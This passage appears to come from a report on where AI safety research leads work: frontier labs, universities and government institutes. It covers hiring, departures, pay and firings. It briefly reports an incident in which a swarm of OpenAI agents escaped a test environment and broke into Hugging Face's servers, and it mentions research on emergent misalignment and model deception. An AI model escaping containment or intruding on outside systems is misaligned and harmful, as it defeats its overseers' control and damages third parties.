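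Many kinds of research can be done outside frontier labs. Truthful AI discovered emergent misalignment in a model that OpenAI sold to the public, and Simplex tested its theory on a tiny model of its own. For leads with agendas like these, a frontier lab mainly offers higher pay, more colleagues and faster experiments.

### When a move is a loss

Whether the field loses when a lead moves from a non-profit to a lab depends on who would otherwise hold each job. Suppose a lead produces research worth 10 units a year at a non-profit and would produce 20 at a lab, where she would have better access and a bigger team. If she turned the lab down, its second choice would produce 16 in the same job, so hiring her adds only 4 units at the lab. The non-profit may lose more than that when she leaves.

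| What happens | Lab | Non-profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays, and the lab hires its second choice | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| She moves, and the non-profit can't replace her | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| She moves, and the lab's second choice takes her old job | 20 | 8 | 28 |

The numbers are made up, but many other values would put the totals in the same order. The field benefits if the non-profit can find a good replacement, and loses if the lab's second choice stays in an ordinary software job while the non-profit's juniors carry on without a lead. The outcome in the second row is probably common among small organisations, since outside organisations told MATS in 2025 that they were short of people who could supervise others. The outcome in the third is more likely at a non-profit that already has two or three senior people.

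In the table, a unit of research is worth the same wherever it is done. People who favour working at labs would dispute this, because a lab can apply its findings directly to a product used by many millions of people. Carlsmith added that labs can set an example to the rest of the industry in how they test for danger, and can share credible evidence of any danger they find. He thought Anthropic was probably good for the world overall, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He would have considered working there even if it weren't, so long as his own work did good.

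The case against starts with a lead's other work for people outside her team. She mentors newcomers, may found an organisation, and can criticise the companies. Moving to a lab affects these three activities very differently.

Research leads seem to keep mentoring after they move to frontier labs. Neel Nanda has done most of his mentoring while at Google DeepMind, and his former mentee Joseph Bloom now works for the British government's AI Security Institute. MATS recruits mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But mentoring two fellows for 12 weeks is a much smaller commitment than employing two junior researchers for several years, which only an employer can do.

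A research lead who works at a lab is less likely to found an organization, at least while she stays there. This may be the largest loss, because founders create jobs that would not otherwise exist. Labs can still contribute indirectly. Hobbhahn and Hoogland both worked under Hubinger at MATS before co-founding Apollo Research and Timaeus, respectively.

### Criticism from inside

An employee who criticises her company risks her job and the value of her stock. Carlsmith negotiated terms before he joined Anthropic. The company has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He said publicly that he thought the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

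Some readers thought Carlsmith should refuse Anthropic stock, since his work might one day lead him to argue for a decision that would lower its price. An Anthropic employee replied that the value of her own stock hardly entered her thinking when she argued for commercially costly decisions. Another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith decided to accept the stock for now and keep the question open. Someone else pointed out that stock can even make a warning more persuasive to colleagues, because they can see that the person giving it would lose money too.

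Hubinger's public comments show how openly a current lab employee can discuss the danger from AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at over 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence.

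Few outside critics have been blunter than Hubinger. But he was describing a danger that his company also talks about, which is easier than saying that a particular product should not have been released. An employee would usually need confidential information to support that kind of claim, and an outsider who was free to make it would usually lack that information. The field therefore needs critics both inside and outside the labs, and some way for them to share what they know.

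### Several agendas under one roof

Concentrating research leads at one company also exposes their work to the same problems. Perez, Olah and Hubinger have all headed safety teams at Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, became a co-lead of alignment science at Anthropic, as Kidd mentioned on The Cognitive Revolution. If Anthropic's managers misjudge which risks matter, or the company runs into trouble, several agendas will suffer at once.

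Carlsmith listed groupthink, reluctance to criticise the company and too much dependence on a single organisation among the dangers of so many safety researchers working at Anthropic. He joined anyway because he thought his project was much better suited to Anthropic than to any other employer, and he accepted that he was adding to the problem.

Each person who reasons this way can be right about their own case, yet together they can leave the field more concentrated than any of them would choose. When Baig and colleagues asked experienced researchers to score proposals, the researchers hardly agreed. If nobody can reliably tell which agenda is best, the field has good reason to spread research leads among employers with different views.

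### Do labs keep their leads?

OpenAI has also lost many research leads. In the summer of 2024, Fortune (2024) listed eight researchers working on the safety of very advanced AI who had recently left the company, including co-founder John Schulman. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had jointly led its Superalignment team, had resigned that May. That autumn, Miles Brundage resigned and OpenAI closed the AGI readiness team he advised, according to The Obsolete Newsletter.

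Leads can also change roles without leaving the company. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to track catastrophic risks. It later reassigned the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then stepped down.

Anthropic has lost people too. Memorandum reported that Mrinank Sharma, its head of safeguards research, resigned in February 2026 and publicly warned about global risks. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team around the same time.

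Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left the company in July 2026. He had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and had run safety systems since 2024, overseeing work on alignment and on tests for dangerous capabilities. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Saachi Jain took over Heidecke's job temporarily. OpenAI had already put safety under a research leader once in the previous two years.

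The timing does not show that Heidecke left because of the merger. The merger may make it easier for safety researchers to influence how models are trained, because they share a boss with the people who train them. But that boss also has to deliver new models, and may prioritize that over safety when the two conflict.

David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned a few months later and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his argument that AI companies need overlapping safeguards, like those of a nuclear power plant, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI said it was continuing to strengthen its safety practices.

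After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Fast growth could make this true even if few people left. If a company doubles its staff every year and nobody leaves, only 9% of them (2^(−3.5)) will have been there for at least three and a half years.

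### The three firings

Robinson's resignation came days after news that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Bot Mutiny found no reported link between the two events. The firings followed an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked the evaluation group METR to investigate. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation, that Korbak was METR's technical contact, and that Wang was a programme manager.

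OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details.

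The three give different accounts of why they were fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she had asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter on October 8, the three denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press and said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

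Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a reasonable rule about confidential information, and an employee who works with outside auditors can break it while trying to do the job well. Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders can't judge how serious the breaches were or whether the company would have overlooked them in an employee it found less troublesome.

The firings can affect other researchers regardless of who is right. The three wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak up, and they feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what auditors can see. If that happened, outside organisations would lose some of the access that lets them study the newest models, and leads who wanted that access would have one more reason to join a lab.

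Some of the people who have left OpenAI since July may not have been research leads. Heidecke clearly directed other people's research, but Robinson led the writing of reports, and Wang managed programmes. Korbak and Balesni were researchers, and their public descriptions of their work don't make clear whether they led anyone. ABC News named no new employer for the three who were fired, but only a week or so had passed. The field will lose little if they take similar jobs elsewhere, and may gain if one of them starts a non-profit.

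### Leaving the labs

Some leads have moved from labs to other employers. Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, and Aaronson went back to his university. Irving also worked at OpenAI before he joined the British institute. The News International now describes him as the institute's former chief scientist, and he is helping to found Hoogland's new organisation. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development.

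These moves suggest that leads flow out of frontier labs as well as into them. A lab can train a lead and pay her well enough that she can later afford to work for a non-profit or without an employer. Leike, however, went straight from one lab to another, and Coxon left the industry altogether. Nobody has counted how many people take each route. The outside organisations gained several unusually capable founders, but four people over many years are few compared with the number of leads a team needs if it triples in size every year.

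Lab employees also make donations that may soon pay for many new posts at non-profits. The Anthropic employee who described the donation match had pledged half of her stock to charity, and said that some colleagues had very large donation plans, most of them still confidential. But several organisations told MATS that they already had money for new staff and couldn't find good enough candidates. Donations won't help them much if the people they want to hire work at the labs.

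## How many professors can lead AI safety groups?

Universities lose research leads to frontier labs too, but they also train new ones. A professor's post makes her a research lead, and the university largely lets her choose what to study. She usually supervises several doctoral students at once, each for about five years, which gives them time to try their own ideas and see some fail. They leave with a doctorate, which even employers who have never heard of MATS and know nobody who could recommend them will recognize.

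Few people get this training. A professor with five students, each staying five years, produces one graduate a year. The mentor in the earlier model took on four newcomers a year, and a tenth of them became leads. To produce as many leads, the professor would need 40% of her students to become leads. That is conceivable after five years of practice, but nobody has measured it.

### Fifteen groups or sixty professors

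The headcount in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* includes 15 active groups or centres run by professors. McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated their size.

| Group | Started | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 2018 | 20 |
| David Krueger (Cambridge) | 2016 | 15 |
| David Bau (Northeastern) | 2022 | 12 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (Berkeley) | 2016 | 10 |
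| Algorithmic Alignment Group (MIT) | 2021 | 10 |
| Sharon Li (Wisconsin–Madison) | 2020 | 10 |
| Yaodong Yang (Peking University) | 2022 | 10 |
| Jacob Steinhardt (Berkeley) | 2016 | 9 |
| Vincent Conitzer (Carnegie Mellon) | 2022 | 8 |
| Max Tegmark (MIT) | 2022 | 5 |
| Dawn Song (Berkeley) | 2020 | 5 |
| Scott Niekum (Massachusetts Amherst) | 2018 | 4 |
| He He (New York University) | 2021 | 4 |
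| Shi Feng (George Washington) | 2024 | 3 |
| Roman Yampolskiy (Louisville) | 2011 | 1 |

They add up to 126 people, about a fifth of the field's technical staff. If the Center for Human-Compatible AI has about 18 technical staff, as one of its researchers told McAleese, the total is 134. The Stanford figure may be too high, because some of the centre's work has little to do with alignment. Two of its three faculty directors are professors of aeronautics and astronautics, according to the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People*, and one of its staff works on testing the safety of autonomous systems.

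Only one of the 15 groups started after 2022, although 30 of the organisations in McAleese's table did. Part of the reason may be that new professors need a year or two to recruit students, and a search for AI safety organisations can easily miss them until then. It also misses established professors who take up safety without renaming their groups.

McAleese's table seems to leave out many professors who could supervise AI safety research. 80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, a directory for people applying to doctoral programmes, had about 59 entries in early 2025. They include Ellie Pavlick at Brown, Martin Wattenberg at Harvard, Jacob Andreas at MIT and Ruth Fong at Princeton, none of whom has a group in the table. The directory probably has gaps too, and a professor can be a suitable supervisor while most of her students work on something else. Chinese groups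 are also easy to miss. Tianxing He, who lists AI safety as one of his two research interests and has recruited doctoral students to start in 2026, isn't in the table either.

How much universities add to the supply of leads depends on whether the number of professors is closer to 15 or 60. With one lead for every seven other people, a field of 604 needs about 75 leads, and at 21% annual growth it needs another 16 each year. If each professor produces one graduate a year and a fifth of those graduates (a guess) go on to lead alignment research, 15 professors would supply three of those 16 leads and 60 would supply 12.

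### Posts, committees and computing

A professor who produces one graduate a year for 30 years trains 30 people and vacates one post. Unless universities add posts, the other 29 have to work elsewhere. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from about 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022, while the share going into academia fell from 42% to 20%, according to Stanford's AI Index as cited in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Some students leave before they finish. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), the head of computer science at the University of Chicago describes a star student with no professional experience who dropped out for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance.

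The number of safety professors can therefore grow only if departments create posts, fill existing ones with safety researchers, or already employ professors who switch to safety. Hiring committees used to be wary. Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University (NYU), wrote in an online comment some years ago that safety was hard to discuss in universities, partly because academics were "increasingly turned off by clumsy, arrogant presentations" of the case for concern. He therefore thought efforts to recruit established machine learning researchers needed careful oversight.

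Universities have since become much more interested in AI. *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) describes rapidly growing demand for philosophers of AI, while the job market for other humanities scholars may be worse than ever. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology announced a new professorship in responsible AI in July 2026 (KIT, 2026). But a hiring committee that wants someone to study how AI affects knowledge, or how companies can use it fairly, may have no interest in someone who studies whether a model will deceive its developers. It is unknown how often committees reject alignment researchers because of their subject. Many candidates avoid this problem by applying as specialists in language or machine learning.

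A shortage of computing power limits even professors who already have a post. Academic labs developed about 65% of large machine learning models in the early 2010s and under 10% in the 2020s, according to 爱范儿. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, joined Google DeepMind because she wanted the data, computing and budget that safety research on frontier models requires. Universities also can't buy models that companies haven't released. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an essay written with Bharat Chandar, Frazier (2026) says company researchers use models months ahead of the public ones. A professor who studies the newest public model may describe faults that the company has already fixed.

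Limited computing power hinders some kinds of safety research less than others. Carnegie Mellon's centre for Conceptual Research on Safe AI (CoRe Safe AI), for example, tries to anticipate problems that today's systems don't yet have, which takes more thought than computing.

### Professors who leave

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on departures from universities to industry. It links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to census employment records from 2001 to 2021. The share of university researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. About 70% of the people who left were still in industry five years later.

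If supervisors left at a rate of 3.4% a year, a student would have a 16% chance (1 − 0.966⁵) of losing hers during a five-year doctorate, compared with 11% at the older rate. With a supervisor under 40, the chance would be 29%. These figures are probably too high for professors, because the data include doctoral students and other junior staff, many of whom would have left anyway. They may also be out of date, since the data end a year before ChatGPT appeared.

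The best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, while the best-paid 1% in universities earned $392,000 (both in 2015 dollars). Most people who move from a university to industry gain much less than that difference. Akcigit and colleagues found that earnings rose by 63% more for researchers who moved to industry than for similar researchers who moved from one university to another. The group that moved to industry also published 65% fewer papers a year, so other researchers can learn less from them.

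Companies tend to hire researchers who would otherwise lead academic groups for decades. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a 2025 study of nearly seven million papers. In the study's model, a highly cited researcher about five years into a career was 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than one with ten years' experience and average citations. These are two extremes, so the difference between ordinary researchers is much smaller.

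The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that when AI professors left North American universities, their departures reduced the number of AI start-ups that students went on to found, presumably because the students had learned less about AI. They counted 211 such departures between 2004 and 2018, 149 for companies and 62 to found start-ups, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. Leading research is different from founding a company, but it also depends on knowing the subject well.

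Professors who kept a university position while working in industry did more harm than those who left completely. Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain* explains that professors who stay part-time have less time for students, and that the university can't hire a full-time replacement while they hold the post. The most prominent professors are also the most likely to keep an affiliation.

This matters more in 2026, because many professors are now taking leave to work at companies. 张 summarises reporting by The Information in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois both joined Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on sabbatical. Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist, expects most colleagues on leave to stay in industry. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's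 resources and return to working with poorly equipped graduate students.

A rough count by The Atlantic found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. That is more than the number of potential supervisors in the 80,000 Hours directory, though most of the 80 presumably don't work on safety. The professors who do safety work are still research leads in the field, but students lose them as supervisors when they move.

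### Two groups, at NYU and MIT

Bowman is an example of a professor who works partly in industry. In 2022 he announced a research centre at NYU, inspired by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, that would run alignment experiments on language models. Open Philanthropy funded its first project, on a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which is right. In *NYU is hiring alignment-interested researchers!*, Bowman offered to match industry pay for the right person and said that a few thoughtful forum posts could be enough to qualify for a job. But he would spend the next year as a visitor at Anthropic and have less time for mentoring, so the centre was short of supervision before it opened, and his first hires had to be fairly independent.

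Bowman didn't come back, and was soon leading a research group at Anthropic. He stopped taking new students at NYU, though he continued to advise research there. In 2023 the NYU group advertised for a postdoc who would lead projects and could develop their own research agenda. The postdoc could have taken over some of the work Bowman no longer had time for. On his page *Advising and Admissions*, he referred prospective students to the group's other senior researchers.

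McAleese lists the group as closed in 2024, which is probably wrong. Bowman says he led it from 2022 to 2024, but NYU announced in July 2026 that the group had joined a Microsoft alliance of outside safety researchers and received a $25,000 gift. The announcement (NYU, 2026) names Bowman, who is still officially an associate professor, and assistant professors He He and Mengye Ren as the group's leaders. Most likely, Bowman stopped running the group in 2024 and his colleagues continued it.

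The group had also begun to train people who went on to lead their own groups. Shi Feng, a postdoc whom Bowman and He supervised together, is now an assistant professor at George Washington University, where he runs the newest group in McAleese's table. According to He's list of former students and postdocs, all three postdocs who left in 2023 and 2024 became assistant professors, while all three doctoral students who graduated in 2024 went to companies (Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind). Six people are a small sample, but their careers suggest that postdocs may be a better place than doctoral programs to look for the next safety professors.

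Dylan Hadfield-Menell has stayed at MIT, where he is now an associate professor. His Algorithmic Alignment Group started in 2021 and had about ten people by 2025. He describes work on the internal workings of AI systems, learning from human feedback, and ways for society to oversee AI. Four of the group's 2025 papers list him last, the supervisor's usual place. Stephen Casper, a doctoral student, is first author of one and second author of two others. The second position often goes to someone who helped a less experienced first author, so Casper was probably already practising part of a lead's job.

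### Paying for more professors

Most of the available money helps professors who already have posts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, offers professors funding for graduate students and postdocs. According to its *AI Safety Community*, it also runs fellowships for doctoral students and postdocs, who need a faculty mentor. This funding lets professors supervise more people, but applicants who can't find a mentor can't get a fellowship.

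Centres have a similar limit. New York State's new centre for AI safety research, based at Binghamton University, brings together more than 80 researchers. Jeannette Wing, one of its leaders, holds her post on an interim basis and is also in charge of research at Columbia (Keswani, *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety*, 2026). If these researchers already work at universities in the state, the centre may give them colleagues and computing, but it won't add many people who can supervise students. Stanford's centre asks companies to pay for membership (Stanford Center for AI Safety, *Industry Partnership & Membership Program*, 2026), which could make it depend on the firms that recruit its students.

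The quickest way to add a professor who leads an AI safety group is probably to persuade an established professor to change subject. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.65 million over three years for Scott Aaronson's group in Texas, and no hiring committee had to approve him. Creating a new chair is slower and costs more. At a 4% annual payout, a $200,000 salary requires a $5 million endowment, and that doesn't cover any students. The same $5 million would pay for three grants like Aaronson's. But the professors might return to their old subjects when the grants ended, whereas the university would look for a new safety researcher whenever a chair in AI safety fell vacant.

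Early-career fellowships would reach people at the stage when companies are most likely to hire them. They can't match the highest salaries, but they might match the typical rise of 63%. On a salary of $120,000, that would cost about $76,000 a year, or $380,000 over five years, which is less than the average Alignment Project grant. Safety researchers at frontier labs probably gain far more than 63%, so a fellowship like this would mostly help keep people who already preferred universities. It would be more useful if the university promised to keep the post after the fellowship ended.

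Funders of chairs and fellowships should also decide in advance what happens when a professor goes on leave. NYU's group survived because two other professors were already there. A university with only one safety professor has nobody to take over her students, and it can't replace her while she still holds the post. A funder could require the post to fall vacant after two years of leave at a company. Some candidates would turn the post down, but the rule would let the university hire a replacement to supervise students.

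## Can governments recruit senior technical leaders?

Governments can create research posts much faster than university departments can, and AI safety institutes can test models before companies release them, which few professors can do. But governments have to recruit from the same small group of people as the frontier labs, at much lower pay. Britain, the United States and the European Union have all tried to recruit senior technical leaders since 2023. The EU's AI Office mainly enforces the law and does little research, but it still needs senior scientists who understand the most capable models.

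### Britain's quick start

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the British government's new AI taskforce in June 2023, the department responsible for technology employed only one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the minister. Hogarth wrote about this in May 2024 for the UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of the taskforce. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by then and now has over 100 technical staff. That is about a sixth of the number McAleese counted in the whole technical field in 2025, though many of the institute's staff study cyber-attacks or biological weapons, not alignment. A staff of 100 would need 12 or 13 leads if each led seven other people.

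In its second progress report, in autumn 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce called persuading leading AI researchers to join the government its hardest challenge, citing the soaring pay of machine learning researchers and the prestige and learning opportunities at top AI organisations. In July 2023, one potential recruit had told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might get some good people, but perhaps never someone like Geoffrey Irving. UK AISI recounts this in the report that announced Irving as its research director, and he later became chief scientist. By May 2024 the research leadership also included Jade Leung, who joined from OpenAI and became chief technology officer, and the Oxford professors Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal.

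Several things made this speed possible. The taskforce started with £100 million and the prime minister's support. The institute still mentions its direct lines to the prime minister's office in its job adverts, and Leung is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its unusual structure is meant to let it operate like a start-up inside the civil service. The government also let it pay more than usual. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In its adverts, the institute has reached that figure by adding a technical allowance to an ordinary civil-service salary, and at the top research grade the allowance has been more than half of the total.

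Well-known people probably also attracted others. The Frontier AI Taskforce had put Yoshua Bengio on its advisory board by September 2023, before it had many staff. A researcher who doubts that a government can do serious research may change her mind once someone she admires has joined. These explanations come mostly from the institute and all applied at the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

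Keeping leaders has been harder. Irving has left as chief scientist and is helping to found Jesse Hoogland's new organisation. In September 2025 the government made Adam Beaumont, formerly the top AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, interim director. He was still interim eight months later.

### The American centre and its directors

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In April 2024 the institute hired Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists him with four other new executives, who joined the director, Elizabeth Kelly, and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi.

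The institute has since changed its name twice and its leadership more than twice. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Commerce announces Kelly as director |
| April 2024 | Christiano becomes head of AI safety |
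| February 2025 | Kelly leaves after the change of president |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns is the choice for director, but loses the post within days to Chris Fall |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, takes over as acting director |
| October 2026 | The White House plans to take over the supervision of three senior officials |
| November 2026 | The centre still has no permanent director |

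Burns had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was the kind of technical leader that governments struggle to attract. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose Fall before Burns had finished joining, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of antipathy towards Anthropic.

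Fall left after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. If so, the government had dropped a specialist in favour of a temporary director and had no successor ready. Raman is a former dean of engineering whose research covered atomic force microscopy and human biomechanics, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). He runs the centre while also running all of NIST.

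In October the White House planned to have three senior officials from the centre report to its science and cyber directors. A White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department, according to reporting by The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The three are unnamed, so it is unclear whether Christiano is one of them. By November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and critics worried about the centre's independence.

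Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, more than two years after he joined, despite a change of president and several changes of director. Transformer describes the centre as small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. So the government was able to recruit a leading alignment researcher and keep him through that turnover.

The centre can't easily add more people like him. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated at the end of September 2026, lists six teams, none of which was hiring. The centre had about $15 million for the year, while the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The American centre also describes itself as a start-up within government, but the British institute had the money and political support to act like one.

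### The EU's long search for a scientist

The European Commission's AI Office opened in May 2024 with two important posts empty, the lead scientific adviser and the head of the AI safety unit. The Commission had filled the rest, several of them with its own officials, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). The adviser's job is to lead the office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI, especially how it tests models, which can influence whether the Commission finds that a company has complied with the EU's AI Act.

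The Commission first looked for the AI Office's lead scientific adviser among its own staff. Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that an insider with the right credentials would be very hard to find, and that without a well-qualified adviser the office would struggle to attract other scientists. In late October, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser* that the Commission would consider outsiders because it had found nobody suitable within the EU institutions.

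The European Commission's *Lead Scientific Adviser for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) offered a temporary contract at grade AD13, one of the higher grades for EU officials. Outsiders had four weeks to apply, from 15 November to 13 December 2024. The basic salary was about €13,500 to €15,000 a month, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024), or €162,000 to €180,000 a year. Dozens of people applied, but the post was still empty in May 2025, according to Euronews (2025). It eventually went to Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the EU began to enforce key parts of the AI Act (University of Oxford, *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*). Matthieu Delescluse became head of the safety unit.

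The EU AI Office hired good researchers without an adviser in place. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, from Oxford and the think tank RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. Petropoulos and Reddel may still be right that a strong adviser would have attracted more people.

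### Pay, passports and politics

The three governments pay senior technical staff about the same. The British maximum of £145,000 is about $195,000, and the general pay scale for American federal employees stops a little below $200,000. A researcher who chose the British maximum over the roughly $550,000 a year estimated for mid-level staff at Anthropic would earn over $1 million less before tax in three years. However, the Star reports that many of the institute's staff have given up multimillion-dollar packages to work there.

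Government pay compares better with pay at non-profits. The maximum British salary is slightly more than Open Philanthropy's fifth-highest-paid person earned in 2023, so most people can move from a non-profit to government without a large pay cut. Less senior jobs at the EU's AI Office pay $55,000 to $120,000, although EU staff pay no national income tax on their salaries.

Citizenship rules exclude many candidates regardless of pay. The American centre hires only US citizens. The European Commission required applicants for technical contract jobs at the AI Office to be EU citizens, though heads of AI risk organisations had told 80,000 Hours that Europeans who knew the field were among the hardest people to find. The British institute says it has hired staff from around the world. Work on weapons or cyber-attacks can also require security clearance, which often takes months and is harder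 to get for people who have recently lived abroad.

Conflict-of-interest rules are a particular problem for people from labs, who often hold much of their wealth in company stock. American federal employees generally can't work on matters that affect their own finances. A researcher with Anthropic shares would have to sell them or stay out of any test of Anthropic's models, which might be the work she knows best. The rule is reasonable, because a test is hard to trust if the tester profits from a good result. In Burns's case, though, his former employer seems to have counted against him by itself, and a researcher at Anthropic who considers a similar job must now allow for that risk.

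Slow hiring also loses candidates, because a strong one can get an offer from a lab in weeks. The AI Office was open for more than five months before outsiders could apply to be its adviser, and it then took at least five more months to choose one. For junior technical jobs, it planned interviews in early 2025 and start dates from that spring. Those jobs came with one-year contracts that could be extended to six years in total, but a candidate planning a three-year project might hesitate to move to Brussels with only the first year guaranteed.

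Elections and political disputes can undo a lead's plans after she arrives. A university would rarely tell a professor to stop publishing, but the Trump administration stopped the American centre from publishing its assessments of models in June 2026, according to Transformer. The centre still released at least one assessment of a Chinese model after that. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it had stopped publishing research by November. Researchers rely on publications to get their next job, so staying becomes riskier. A bill in the House of Representatives would put the centre's duties into law and raise its budget to $20 million. According to Transformer, the added stability might help it attract people.

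### What a government can offer

Access to models is the clearest advantage government institutes have over universities. Leading companies let the American centre test their most capable models before release, though only voluntarily. The British institute has similar arrangements and has found faults that companies list in their safety documents for new models. But its researchers do not learn how companies train the models, which makes it harder to find the cause of a fault.

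The three differ more in how much influence they offer recruits. The British institute has no power to regulate, but it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation. The AI Office has legal powers, and its adviser can shape how it uses them. The American centre had neither kind of influence in the summer of 2026, when the government restricted exports of two Anthropic models. It had tested the technology, but Transformer found that officials close to the president made the decision and that the tests seemed to have mattered little.

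Britain's experience suggests that a sense of public duty attracts some people whom pay alone would not. It probably works best when they also believe that the government will use their findings. Nobody has surveyed the people who turned these jobs down, so explanations of why they did are mostly guesswork.

### New leads or the same ones

Governments have mostly hired experienced people away from other employers. The eleven technical recruits named in the table below, including Joseph Bloom of the British institute, are examples.

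| Came from | Recruits |
|---|---|
| AI companies | Irving, Leung, Burns, Möller |
| Universities | Summerfield, Gal, Brauner, Abate |
| Non-profits | Christiano, Bloom |
| Another government body | Grosse-Holz |

None of them was a newcomer to research, and some were already leads. The sample is biased, because governments announce their famous recruits and seldom mention the juniors they train. Even so, a new institute probably has to start this way, since it needs people who can supervise from its first day. Two of the professors, Summerfield and Abate, came from neighbouring subjects, so the field gained a little from them. Christiano's appointment took him away from the non-profit he had founded.

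An institute can eventually add leads to the field by training its own juniors. Suppose the British institute has 12 leads who each supervise seven people there but would have supervised five elsewhere. The institute then provides supervised work for 24 more people, and if a fifth of them become leads, the field gains about five. Those five would take years to train, and they are fewer than the 12 leads that other employers lack in the meantime. The gain is much larger if the 12 supervised nobody in their previous jobs, or would not otherwise have worked on safety.

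UK AISI recruits people early in their careers. One of its adverts, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, was open to research scientists from junior to principal level. Its Alignment Project also pays for supervised jobs in other organisations. The American centre can do much less of this while its teams aren't hiring.

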